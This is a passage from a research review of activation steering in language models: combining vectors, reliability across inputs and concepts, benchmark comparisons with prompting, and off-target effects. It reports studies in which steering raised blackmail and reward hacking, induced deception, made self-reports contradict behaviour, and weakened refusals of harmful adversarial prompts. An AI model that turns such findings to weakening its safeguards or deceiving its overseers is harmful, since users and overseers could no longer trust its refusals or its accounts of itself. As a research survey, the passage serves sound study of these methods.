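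In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) returned to plain addition with newer and larger models (two Llama and two Qwen, with 8 to 70 billion parameters). They steered the language of the answer, its brevity, and whether the model refuses harmful requests. They added each vector at the layer and strength that had worked best for it alone. They calculated the overall score as a harmonic mean of success on each attribute and the relevance of the answer, so a high score on one could not make up for failure on another.

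Language and refusal combined well, scoring higher on average than prompting in all four models. Language and brevity combined less well and generally scored below prompting. All three together scored above prompting in every model, but results varied more across languages than for either pair.

The comparison with prompting makes steering look better than it is wherever refusal is involved. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will often refuse even when the prompt tells it not to, and Kang and colleagues mention that their prompted models frequently did. Steering did worse than prompting on language and brevity, the only combination without this advantage. One of their examples of success is a short German answer from Llama-3.1-8B to a question about vaccines, but it contains "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit", which has two grammatical mistakes.

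Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly orthogonal. The language and refusal vectors were nearly orthogonal, while the language and brevity vectors overlapped slightly in late layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal vector weakened language control only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector. The explanation is tentative, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, because these overlaps appeared in late layers but the vectors were added at early and middle ones.

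Kocielnik and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that pushes can add up. They combined a vector that changes what a model does in the risk games with one that changes what it says about itself. The two kinds of vector were nearly orthogonal. When both pointed towards more risk or both towards less, self-report and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. Reversing the sign of the self-report vector raised the share of cases in which the two moved in opposite directions from 8.5% to 77.4%, with a range of 69% to 89% across the four models. A model could then describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

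Unlike the earlier tests, this one pushed two related things, behaviour and self-report, in opposite directions, and it mostly worked. The combination succeeded less often when the behaviour vector spilled over more into self-report. Success fell by 3.8 percentage points for each unit of spillover, where a unit is the typical spread of effects from random vectors.

The test was easier than it sounds, though, because the models answered the questionnaires and played the games in separate sessions, so no single answer had to satisfy both vectors. The experiment shows that a second vector need not undo the effect of the first, but not that a model can follow both in one reply, as it would have to for someone who wants more medical detail and less legal detail. The result also counts any change in the right direction as a success, however small.

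*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested what steering individual features changed and whether the features interacted. There were almost no interactions, so the effect of steering two features together was close to the sum of their separate effects. But a single feature often changed many concepts, so effects can add up even when features don't control concepts separately. A user who knows that effects add can measure each vector's side effects once, then predict or even cancel those of any combination. The paper tested idealised settings, so the result would need confirming for the vectors people actually use.

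Some of the difficulty may not come from steering. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Fritz, 2026) used ordinary prompts to ask language models for one or two qualities, such as humour and persuasiveness, at a chosen level. Control often got worse when the prompt asked for two, even though the qualities were meant to be separable. If a model can't write something both funny and persuasive when asked, a pair of steering vectors may not make it do so either. Hewitt also cites Hong and colleagues (2026, Findings of EMNLP), who report difficulty controlling several concepts robustly and offer techniques for improving robustness.

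### Why forty vectors crowd out the text

Adding more steering vectors reduces each one's influence, even when the vectors are orthogonal and don't interact directly. In most current language models, each attention module and each feedforward network first rescales the activation to a standard length. It therefore responds to each vector's share of the whole activation, which shrinks as other vectors are added.

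Suppose the unsteered activation has length 1, each steering vector has length 0.5, and all of them are at right angles to one another and to the activation. With $n$ vectors, the rescaled activation contains $0.5/\sqrt{1+0.25n}$ of each vector and $1/\sqrt{1+0.25n}$ of the original:

| Vectors added | Share of each vector | Share of the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
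| 10 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

With forty vectors, each has a third of the influence it had alone, and so does the original activation, which holds what the user asked about. Making the vectors longer restores their influence but further reduces that of the original activation. Orthogonal vectors don't solve this problem, which is separate from the spillover between overlapping directions.

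*GEMS* (Deng, 2026) reports that models collapse when several directions are added without constraints, and traces the collapse to two independent causes. The pushes build up across layers until the activations are unlike anything from training, and vectors that are not orthogonal weaken one another. Averaging the vectors, or rescaling their sum to a fixed length, prevents the build-up but weakens each vector. The inherently interpretable model described earlier rescales the sum, so with ten orthogonal concepts of equal size, each would get about a third of its usual push.

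### Other ways to combine several controls

Most researchers have responded to these problems by changing how they combine vectors. The simplest change is to apply each vector at a separate place in the model, which still requires no training. Kang and colleagues review earlier attempts to do this. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) combined two instructions at different layers of one model, and Scalena and colleagues (2024) combined language, safety and formality by steering individual attention heads throughout another. The trial by van der Weij and colleagues (2024) remains the largest of these, with five behaviours.

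A second approach is to make the vectors orthogonal. One can do this afterwards, by subtracting from each vector the part it shares with the others, at the cost in length that the previous section calculated. Or one can train the vectors together with a penalty for overlap, such as

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) include a penalty on overlap and train gates that select which vectors to apply at each token. Training lets the vectors adapt to one another, but adding a forty-first domain may require retraining the vectors for the other forty.

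Other methods intervene outside the middle layers of the model. According to Kang and colleagues, Radevski and colleagues (2026) train special input tokens for combining instructions. Han and colleagues (2024) learn a matrix for each behaviour, apply it just before the model computes its next-token probabilities, and add two matrices to control sentiment and toxicity together. Intervening this late leaves few layers in which two pushes could interact, but it also gives the model less opportunity to plan a text around them.

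A more radical step is to give up fixed directions. Oozeer (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, trains one non-linear classifier to recognise many attributes in an activation, and then moves the activation in whatever direction most increases the scores of the wanted ones. In its basic form the update is

$$h \;\to\; h + \eta\, \nabla_h \sum_{k \in T} g_k(h)$$

where $g_k$ is the classifier's score for attribute $k$, $T$ is the set of wanted attributes and $\eta$ is the size of the step. If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would amount to adding the weights of several probes. With a non-linear classifier, the direction depends on what the activation already contains. An activation that is already polite can get a push mostly towards weddings, and a new calculation after each step can correct for interactions.

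The method still has the problem with the second premise, because a classifier can become more confident without any change in what the model writes. The method therefore has to be judged by the text it produces. Oozeer tested it with three families of models on ToneBank and DebateMix, two benchmarks for combining attributes. Li, Li and Huang (2026) also let the direction vary with context in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*. They argue that a fixed vector fails because the direction that strengthens a concept varies across the activation space, and that steering several attributes makes this worse.

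Another way to avoid the build-up of length is to rotate the activation towards the wanted direction, keeping its length the same, instead of adding a vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists ORBIT among the methods that rotate activations within a subspace and adapt the strength as they go. ORBIT, by Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), checks at each token which attributes need correcting and can give weak ones an extra push. Across three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they report stronger and more balanced control of several attributes than with earlier training-free methods, and more coherent text.

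*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) replaces each vector with a matrix that keeps some directions of the activation and shrinks others, and combines these matrices by logical operations. In the standard mathematics of conceptors, the operation for "both" is

$$C_1 \wedge C_2 = \left(C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I\right)^{-1}$$

If two matrices each keep half of the activation along some direction, combining them with "both" keeps a third. If one keeps everything along a direction and the other keeps 1%, the combination keeps 1%. The operation therefore suits concepts that share directions. When two concepts have little in common, it removes most of what is distinctive about each, so applying it to politeness and weddings won't necessarily produce polite talk about weddings.

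These methods make steering more capable by letting the change depend on the input, but they lose part of what made fixed vectors attractive. A user can label, test and remove a fixed vector as a single object. When the direction depends on the activation and on which other attributes are active, the user has to test a procedure instead, and a good result for weddings alone is weaker evidence of how the procedure will behave when politeness and family law are also switched on.

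## How steering performs over many concepts taken one at a time

Steering with forty vectors at once can only work if each vector works on its own. The founding papers did not show whether that many vectors would each work, because even the broadest paper covered fewer than twenty concepts. From 2024, researchers tested steering on dozens and then hundreds of concepts, nearly always with one vector at a time.

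In these tests, success varies across inputs, concepts and models, and an average can hide this variation. An average success rate of 70% could mean that every vector fails on 30% of inputs, or that 70% of the vectors always work and the rest never do. The second case is much easier to handle, because a user can test the vectors and discard the bad ones.

### One vector on many inputs

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined how a steering vector affects each input separately. They applied the method of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 datasets of two-choice questions, many about personas and attitudes. They used two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, both now several generations old.

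For each question, Tan and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores (logits) for the two answers:

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ is the other one. The gap is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so raising it by 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to $m$ against strength. The slope of this line is the steerability. If it is negative for some input, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely on that input.

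Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope, so steering was almost as likely to move the model in the wrong direction as in the right one. In some datasets, the inputs fell into two clusters, and sometimes one cluster responded in the opposite direction to the one intended.

The format of the questions caused part of the variation in how well steering worked from one input to another. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "A" and others when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained a large share of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

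Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, got a similar result on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B. Steering moved $m$ the wrong way on about a third of inputs overall, and on between 3% and 50% of inputs in individual datasets. If the effects across inputs follow a bell curve, the average effect is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero overall, compared with about 1.9 in the best dataset.

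These shares count any decrease in $m$, however small. Many small decreases would leave the model's answer unchanged, so steering made fewer than a third of the answers worse. But someone who needs steering to raise $m$ on nearly every input could use only the best few of these vectors.

### What predicts a reliable vector

Braun and colleagues found two measures that predict which vectors are reliable. Both need only recorded activations. For each training question $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the activation with the desired answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is their average cosine with it:

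$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\delta_i \cdot v}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

If this value is near 1, every question needs nearly the same steering, but if it is near 0, the average steering suits few of them.

The other measure is the discriminability index, which compares the gap between the two classes with the spread within them. In its usual form it is

$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

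where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each class's scores along the steering vector. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, a $d'$ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92.

Datasets that did well on either measure had larger average effects and fewer inputs that steering pushed the wrong way. The two measures correlate, so they partly repeat the same information. A user with forty candidate domains could calculate both in minutes and drop the worst domains before generating any text. However, a good value doesn't guarantee that steering will work, as the inverted directions showed.

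In the same experiments, Braun and colleagues made vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. All seven kinds worked about equally well on average, yet the cosine between two vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If nearly orthogonal vectors can promote the same behaviour, a low cosine between a medical and a legal vector doesn't show that they control different things.

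Braun (2025) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a fixed vector is often too simple to approximate how the model represents a behaviour. Tan and colleagues considered that explanation, but also that the datasets might have been too small or too poor, or that the model might represent a behaviour people name with one word as several behaviours. The last possibility seems especially likely for domains. "Medical advice" covers working out a dose, listing the causes of a cough and comforting someone before an operation, and there is no obvious reason for a model to use one direction for all three.

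#### Inputs unlike the training examples

A vector also has to work when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then steered with vectors made without those instructions. Behaviours that were easy to steer before the change mostly stayed easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because users often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

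In a newer test, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* applied vectors made from English examples to requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In Gemma-2-2B, difference-of-means vectors added almost as much of the concept as they did in English (0.309 against 0.314, on a scale from 0 to 2). But the answers became less fluent and less relevant, so the overall gain was only 46% of the gain in English, while prompting kept all of its gain.

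### Five hundred concepts in one benchmark

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can write a good answer of its own while being steered. Two-choice questions don't test this, because they measure only whether a vector changes the model's preference between prepared answers. The study covered 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning.

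AxBench takes its concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, from a public list of descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses, and another language model wrote 72 that express the concept. Every method learned from these examples and was then evaluated on two separate tests.

For detection, a method had to distinguish new texts with the concept from texts without it. Some of the latter were deliberately difficult, because they used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model answered everyday requests while the method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how far it expressed the concept ($c$), how relevant it was to the request ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

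$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths on one half of the requests and scored the method on the other half.

These are averages over two layers in each model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights, and ReFT-r1 is a vector that Wu and colleagues trained jointly for detection and steering.

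| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The table is strong evidence against the second premise, that a direction which detects a concept also controls it. The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept raises AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers the steering score. High AUROC was also easy to get here, since a classifier that used word counts instead of activations reached 0.914.

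We can convert the steering scores into rough success rates. An answer that gets at least one point on each of the three scales has a harmonic mean between 1 and 2, and every other answer gets 0. With ordinary difference-of-means vectors for newly chosen concepts, the average of 0.239 at the best strength therefore means that between 12% and 24% of answers met even this minimal standard. For prompting, the range is 45% to 89%.

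The set-up put the difference of means at some disadvantage. One model wrote the texts with the concept and another wrote the texts without it, in response to different requests, so subtracting the averages also captures differences in style and subject. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* avoided this problem by having a single model write both responses to each request, but the difference of means still did poorly. On 50 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, it raised the concept score by 0.31, compared with 0.96 for prompting.

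### How far later methods have closed the gap

The low scores came mostly from how people made the vectors. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a successful prompt changes a model's activations, then trained vectors to reproduce those changes. They ran the same response through the model with and without the instruction that produced it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token.

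Their best method therefore sets a strength for each token from the activation $h$ itself:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,[w \cdot h + b]_+\, v$$

Here $\alpha$ is an overall strength, and training determines $w$, $b$ and the vector $v$. The bracket equals zero when its contents are negative, so the method can leave a token alone. They also trained fixed vectors without this feature, which makes it possible to see how much each change contributes. On the parts of AxBench that use layer 20, the scores were:

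| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate prompting, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Such vectors at every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| The same with a strength for each token | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

In the larger model, training a single fixed vector nearly tripled the score. With a fixed vector at every layer, steering roughly matched prompting in both models. AxBench's original result therefore doesn't show that fixed vectors are too weak to steer most concepts.

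The improvement has drawbacks, though. Training requires a prompt that already produces the behaviour, so the method mostly gives users a more efficient or adjustable way to get what they can already get by prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that the method also needs more examples than the difference of means to approach its full effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the best method beat prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly, but its answers were noticeably less relevant.

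Prompting also outperforms steering on some kinds of instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting rules, such as the number of sections in an answer. Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of them when prompted and 72% under the best steering method. Combining the two raised the rate to 93%, which is probably the most useful result for someone building a product.

Other recent results are hard to compare. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.867 for a small trained add-on called a shift adapter, on all 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. It reports 0.914 for LoRA, which scored only about 0.64 on the same model in the original benchmark. If retraining a baseline can change its score by 0.27, smaller gaps between methods from different papers mean little. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's conclusion about sparse autoencoders and argues that they can beat simple baselines.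 In its comparison, steering can use any of 20 strengths for each feature, while prompting has nothing to tune.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* provides the fairest comparison so far, testing 23 methods under matched conditions. Some, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, beat prompting on AxBench's score. But every steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects, averaged over eleven measures.

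### Which kinds of behaviour steer well

The 500 concepts in AxBench are mostly narrow subjects and turns of phrase, but controlling a model across domains requires knowing how results differ between kinds of behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared 50 behaviours in five categories. They steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 graded how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

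| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering could make the model use double spacing, but it was often worse than prompting at making it write in capitals.

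Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A vector can make a model more anxious or more flattering in whatever it writes, but answering in the manner of Marie Curie also requires facts about radium and Paris. The model has those facts, since a prompt brings them out, but adding a vector doesn't reliably do so. "Doctor" was among the clearest failures, scoring 40 to 60 points lower with steering than with prompting. If this explanation is right, medicine and law should be harder to steer than politeness because they depend heavily on knowledge.

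The ranking is not entirely certain. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, where Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, stock characters and style reached the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower and began to decline at a lower strength. Public figures did worst in both comparisons. The table also omits answer quality. Averaged over all behaviours, relevance was 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence was lower with steering by a similar amount.

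Bas and Novak also found that the size of the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict success (a correlation of −0.05). This may not conflict with Braun and colleagues' result, because their measure, $d'$, divides the gap by the spread within each set of examples. Two sets with a wide gap between them can still overlap if the examples in each are widely scattered.

#### 171 emotions in one model

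The most encouraging evidence about a large set of related concepts comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). It studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model far more capable than the small open models in most steering research. The paper's 171 emotion vectors become active in contexts where the emotion fits, according to the summary *Emotion Concepts in LLMs*. Many emotions overlap, so this is good evidence for the first premise, that a model can have a usable direction for each of many overlapping concepts.

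A vector that becomes active in the right context is detecting something, but the causal evidence in that summary covers only one emotion, desperation. Strengthening its vector made the model more likely to resort to blackmail and to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. This shows that at least one of the 171 vectors can change important behaviour, but it doesn't establish control for the other 170.

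It also doesn't show that the vector acts on desperation alone. Panic and hopelessness presumably have nearby directions, so strengthening desperation may strengthen them too. Someone who only wanted the model to sound desperate, perhaps for a character in a novel, would consider an increase in blackmail a serious off-target effect.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, offers a reason why such vectors might exist. Training pushes the model to act like a character with human-like traits, so it may naturally develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. Emotions would then be among what Bas and Novak call dispositions, the kind of concept for which steering works best. If so, success in steering emotions is weaker evidence that steering would work for a subject like tax law.

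### Whether difficult concepts only need a longer search

Most of these studies steer every concept at the same one or two layers, and a concept that fails there might work well at another. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* ("rank-1" means using one direction), argue that this explains much of the variation between concepts. They say that a single vector that works usually exists, and that the difficulty is how much searching it takes to find the right layer and strength.

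One study tested steering on 20 concepts, including humour, hedging and a fondness for nautical language, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, a search program tried 50 combinations of layer and steering strength. Steering worked over a wide range of settings for some concepts but only in a narrow range for others, which a study with one fixed layer could easily have missed.

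To shorten the search, they calculated $A$, the average cosine between all pairs of difference vectors from the training examples, at each layer. This is close to Braun and colleagues' measure. If every difference has length 1, directional agreement is approximately $\sqrt{A}$, so an $A$ of 0.25 corresponds to an agreement of 0.5. Steering was more likely to work well at layers with a high $A$. When the program searched only the 15 layers with the highest $A$, it needed 8.2 trials on average to come within 5% of the best result it found, compared with 13.7 when it searched all layers. The best result hardly changed on average, but the shortcut noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points out of 100.

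Some concepts stayed difficult even with a good search. To explain them, Robertson and colleagues define a concept's granularity as

$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average cosine between difference vectors that come from the same question but different instructions. $G$ is high when the instructions agree about which way to push on each question, but that direction changes from one question to the next. Concepts with higher granularity took longer to search (a correlation of 0.44) and reached lower best scores (−0.46). The second figure means that granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in best scores.

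This partly weakens the main argument. Concepts with low granularity matched or beat prompting after a search, but those with high granularity remained clearly below it however long the program searched, because no single direction suits every question. Low values of $G$ are also harder to interpret than they look. On Gemma-3-27B, ten of the twenty concepts had a $G$ below 1, which means that instructions for the same question disagreed more than difference vectors did on average. This more likely reflects inconsistent instructions than an especially stable concept.

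The scoring was also generous, because Robertson and colleagues averaged a concept score and a coherence score, each out of 100. A perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept therefore gets 50, whereas it would get zero in AxBench. The search used the same 100 questions as the final scoring, which makes the best results look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

Even so, the paper makes a good case that studies with fixed layers underestimate what a single vector can do. Each trial in its search requires 100 graded answers, so 50 trials for each of forty domains would require 200,000. The search also finds the best setting only for a vector used alone. If vectors interact, the best layer and strength for the medical vector may change once the legal vector is active.

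### From one model to another

How easy a concept is to steer seems to carry over fairly well from one model to another. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between their datasets' steerability in Llama and in Qwen, although the two models differ in size, design and training data. Robertson and colleagues found that the concepts whose direction depended most on the question tended to be the same in all three of their models, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.87. A list of easy and difficult domains may therefore still apply after a change of model, even though the vectors themselves do not.

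Whether a method works at all may be less stable across models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on many more models than the methods' inventors had used. None of the three adds a difference of means, so the results are only indirect evidence about the method this argument relies on.

One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. The original results covered only the first Llama models. DoLa raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%. Across nine other models, it helped one, left most about the same and made some worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%.

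The other two methods are closer to steering vectors. Both are meant to capture a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, from prompts that contain worked examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on those prompts, and researchers add it to the activations for a prompt without examples. A task vector replaces an activation instead of being added to it. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 11 tasks in 36 models from 14 families, and task vectors on the same tasks in somewhat fewer models.

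Da Silva and colleagues counted how often each method reached at least 90% of the accuracy that the model achieved with five examples in its prompt. Function vectors did so in 20% of model-task combinations with default settings, and in 52% after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads. Task vectors did so in 35%. The best layer varied widely, and none of the design features they examined explained which models responded to steering. However, task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion or more parameters.

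The improvement from 20% to 52% supports Robertson and colleagues' point that poor settings can make a method look worse than it is. But the best settings depended on both the model and the task, so someone who changes models would have to search again for every domain, and could still find that about half of them fall short.

### What tests of single vectors leave unmeasured

AxBench scores each answer on the target concept, relevance and fluency, but not on the other 499 concepts. A vector for divorce law that also brought up inheritance law would lose no points, as long as the answer still fit the request. Testing for this would be fairly easy, because a judge could grade the existing answers for other concepts without any new steering. Even a sample of closely related pairs of concepts would be informative.

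The requests in AxBench also differ from the ones that matter for controlling domains. They are general and mostly unrelated to the concept, and a vector scores well if it makes the model work the concept in anyway. A company that steers medical answers, by contrast, wants a vector that changes how the model handles questions about medicine and has no effect on questions about holidays. AxBench also doesn't test whether subtracting a vector removes a concept from text where it would normally appear, as a user who wants less legal detail would need.

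Testing vectors separately also can't show whether they fail on the same requests, which determines how quickly errors compound as a user adds vectors. If several vectors tended to fail on the same awkward requests, a user could perhaps learn to recognise those requests. Finding out requires running the vectors on the same inputs and recording which ones fail on each.

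## Off-target effects on related behaviours and general abilities

AxBench checks that a steered answer is fluent and relevant, and many other studies add a standard benchmark such as MMLU. A model can pass these checks even if steering has changed behaviours closely related to the target.

Steering is more likely to unintentionally change related behaviours than unrelated ones. The directions for related behaviours are more likely to overlap with the steering vector, and the model often scores the possible responses almost equally. Suppose a side effect of steering is to lower the top answer's score by 1 relative to the alternative. The model will still answer an arithmetic question correctly if the right answer led by 5, but if recommending a doctor led naming a drug dose by only 0.5, it will now name the dose.

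### Side effects at strengths that leave exam scores intact

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already shown this problem in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now many generations old. Anthropic steered with single features from a sparse autoencoder instead of differences of means. It chose 29 features related to social bias and politics, out of millions, and varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, which Anthropic called the "sweet spot", accuracy on MMLU and on a test of biomedical knowledge changed little for any of the 29 features, but outside that range it fell sharply.

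Steering had off-target effects even inside the sweet spot. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%, so someone choosing features by the texts that activate them would have picked the less effective one for controlling answers about immigration.

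A feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced bias in all nine categories tested, including age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without lowering accuracy. This spillover is useful for reducing bias overall, but not for controlling each category separately.

Anthropic estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers, so small differences are unreliable. It also applied steering while the model processed the question, which may have changed how the model interpreted it. More importantly, a preliminary comparison found that prompts had off-target effects similar to those of steering. Part of the link between abortion and immigration may therefore come from associations learned from the training texts, which any method of control would have to overcome.

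### Three kinds of specificity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity, or freedom from side effects. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it still preserves these related behaviours when the inputs differ from those used to build and tune the vector, such as inputs written to mislead the model.

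In a review of twelve earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks, eight measured general specificity. Only one properly measured control specificity, and another did so partly. None measured robust specificity.

Their own experiments cover two uses of steering. One reduces overrefusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. This use should preserve a related behaviour, refusing harmful requests. The robustness test checks whether the model still refuses them when they come in adversarial prompts, written to get around its safeguards.

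The other use makes a model rely on a given passage that contradicts what it learned in training. In one example, the model is asked who won the 1994 American college basketball championship. Arkansas won, but the passage lists Duke as the winner, so a faithful model answers "Duke". The model should still answer "Arkansas" when it has no passage, or when the passage is about Kentucky winning in 1996, which doesn't answer the question.

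Goyal and Daumé compared five methods in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three were familiar from AxBench: the difference of means, the weights of a linear probe, and ReFT-r1. The fourth optimises a vector directly to make the desired answers more likely. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes separate directions for the target and the related behaviour, then subtracts from the first some of what it shares with the second. Averaging their results over the five methods and four models gives the following:

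| | Overrefusal: before steering | Change (points) | Faithfulness: before steering | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | 75% | +14 | 49% | +17 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 49% | −3 | 49% | −3 |
| Related behaviour, ordinary inputs | 93% | −1 | 35% | −1 |
| Related behaviour, robustness test | 67% | −16 | 27% | −18 |

The related behaviour's score on the robustness test fell in all 40 combinations of use, model and method. In the faithfulness experiments, the average model lost about two thirds of its ability to ignore an irrelevant passage but lost almost nothing on ordinary inputs.

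Steering mostly preserved general abilities. The main exception was the directly optimised vector, which lowered MMLU accuracy by 29 points in Qwen when it targeted overrefusal and by 27 points in the larger Llama model when it targeted faithfulness. One maths result is uninformative because Gemma scored 0% before steering, mostly for ignoring the required answer format. But Goyal and Daumé found no clear loss when they graded Gemma more leniently.

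Control specificity also held in most cases, although four of the twenty overrefusal runs significantly weakened ordinary refusals, by 7 to 10 points. The good average partly reflects tuning. For overrefusal, the researchers chose the strength that produced the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. This favours settings that preserve refusals of requests like those in the validation set, but doesn't protect refusals of other kinds of requests.

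To explain the failures in the overrefusal experiments, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations for different kinds of request. Harmful requests in adversarial prompts lay close to harmless requests, so steering the model towards complying with one group also affected the other. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the plots show only two dimensions of the activations. Something similar may have happened in the faithfulness experiments, where the vector seems to have made the model more likely to answer from the passage, whether or not the passage was relevant.

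*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found in six models that vectors for harmless traits unrelated to refusal can also weaken or strengthen a model's refusals, depending on the trait.

The robustness results matter for overlapping domains even if nobody tries to mislead the model. A user would probably test a medical vector on medical questions and then on ordinary legal questions. Neither set would include a question about an employer reading a worker's medical file, so good results on both would be limited evidence of how the vector affects such a question.

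### Which behaviours move together

Goyal and Daumé measured one related behaviour for each target, while *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measures many more. The benchmark, which first appeared in 2025 as SteeringControl, uses 18 datasets to measure refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, and several kinds of social and moral behaviour. The main experiments steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce each of five behaviours separately: refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, contradicting a given text, and inventing facts. Siu and colleagues treat reduced refusal as a test of a model's robustness rather than something users should want.

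They calculate two scores. Let $y_d$ be the model's score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ its score afterwards. If $P$ is the set of datasets for the steered behaviour and $Q$ is the set for all the others, then

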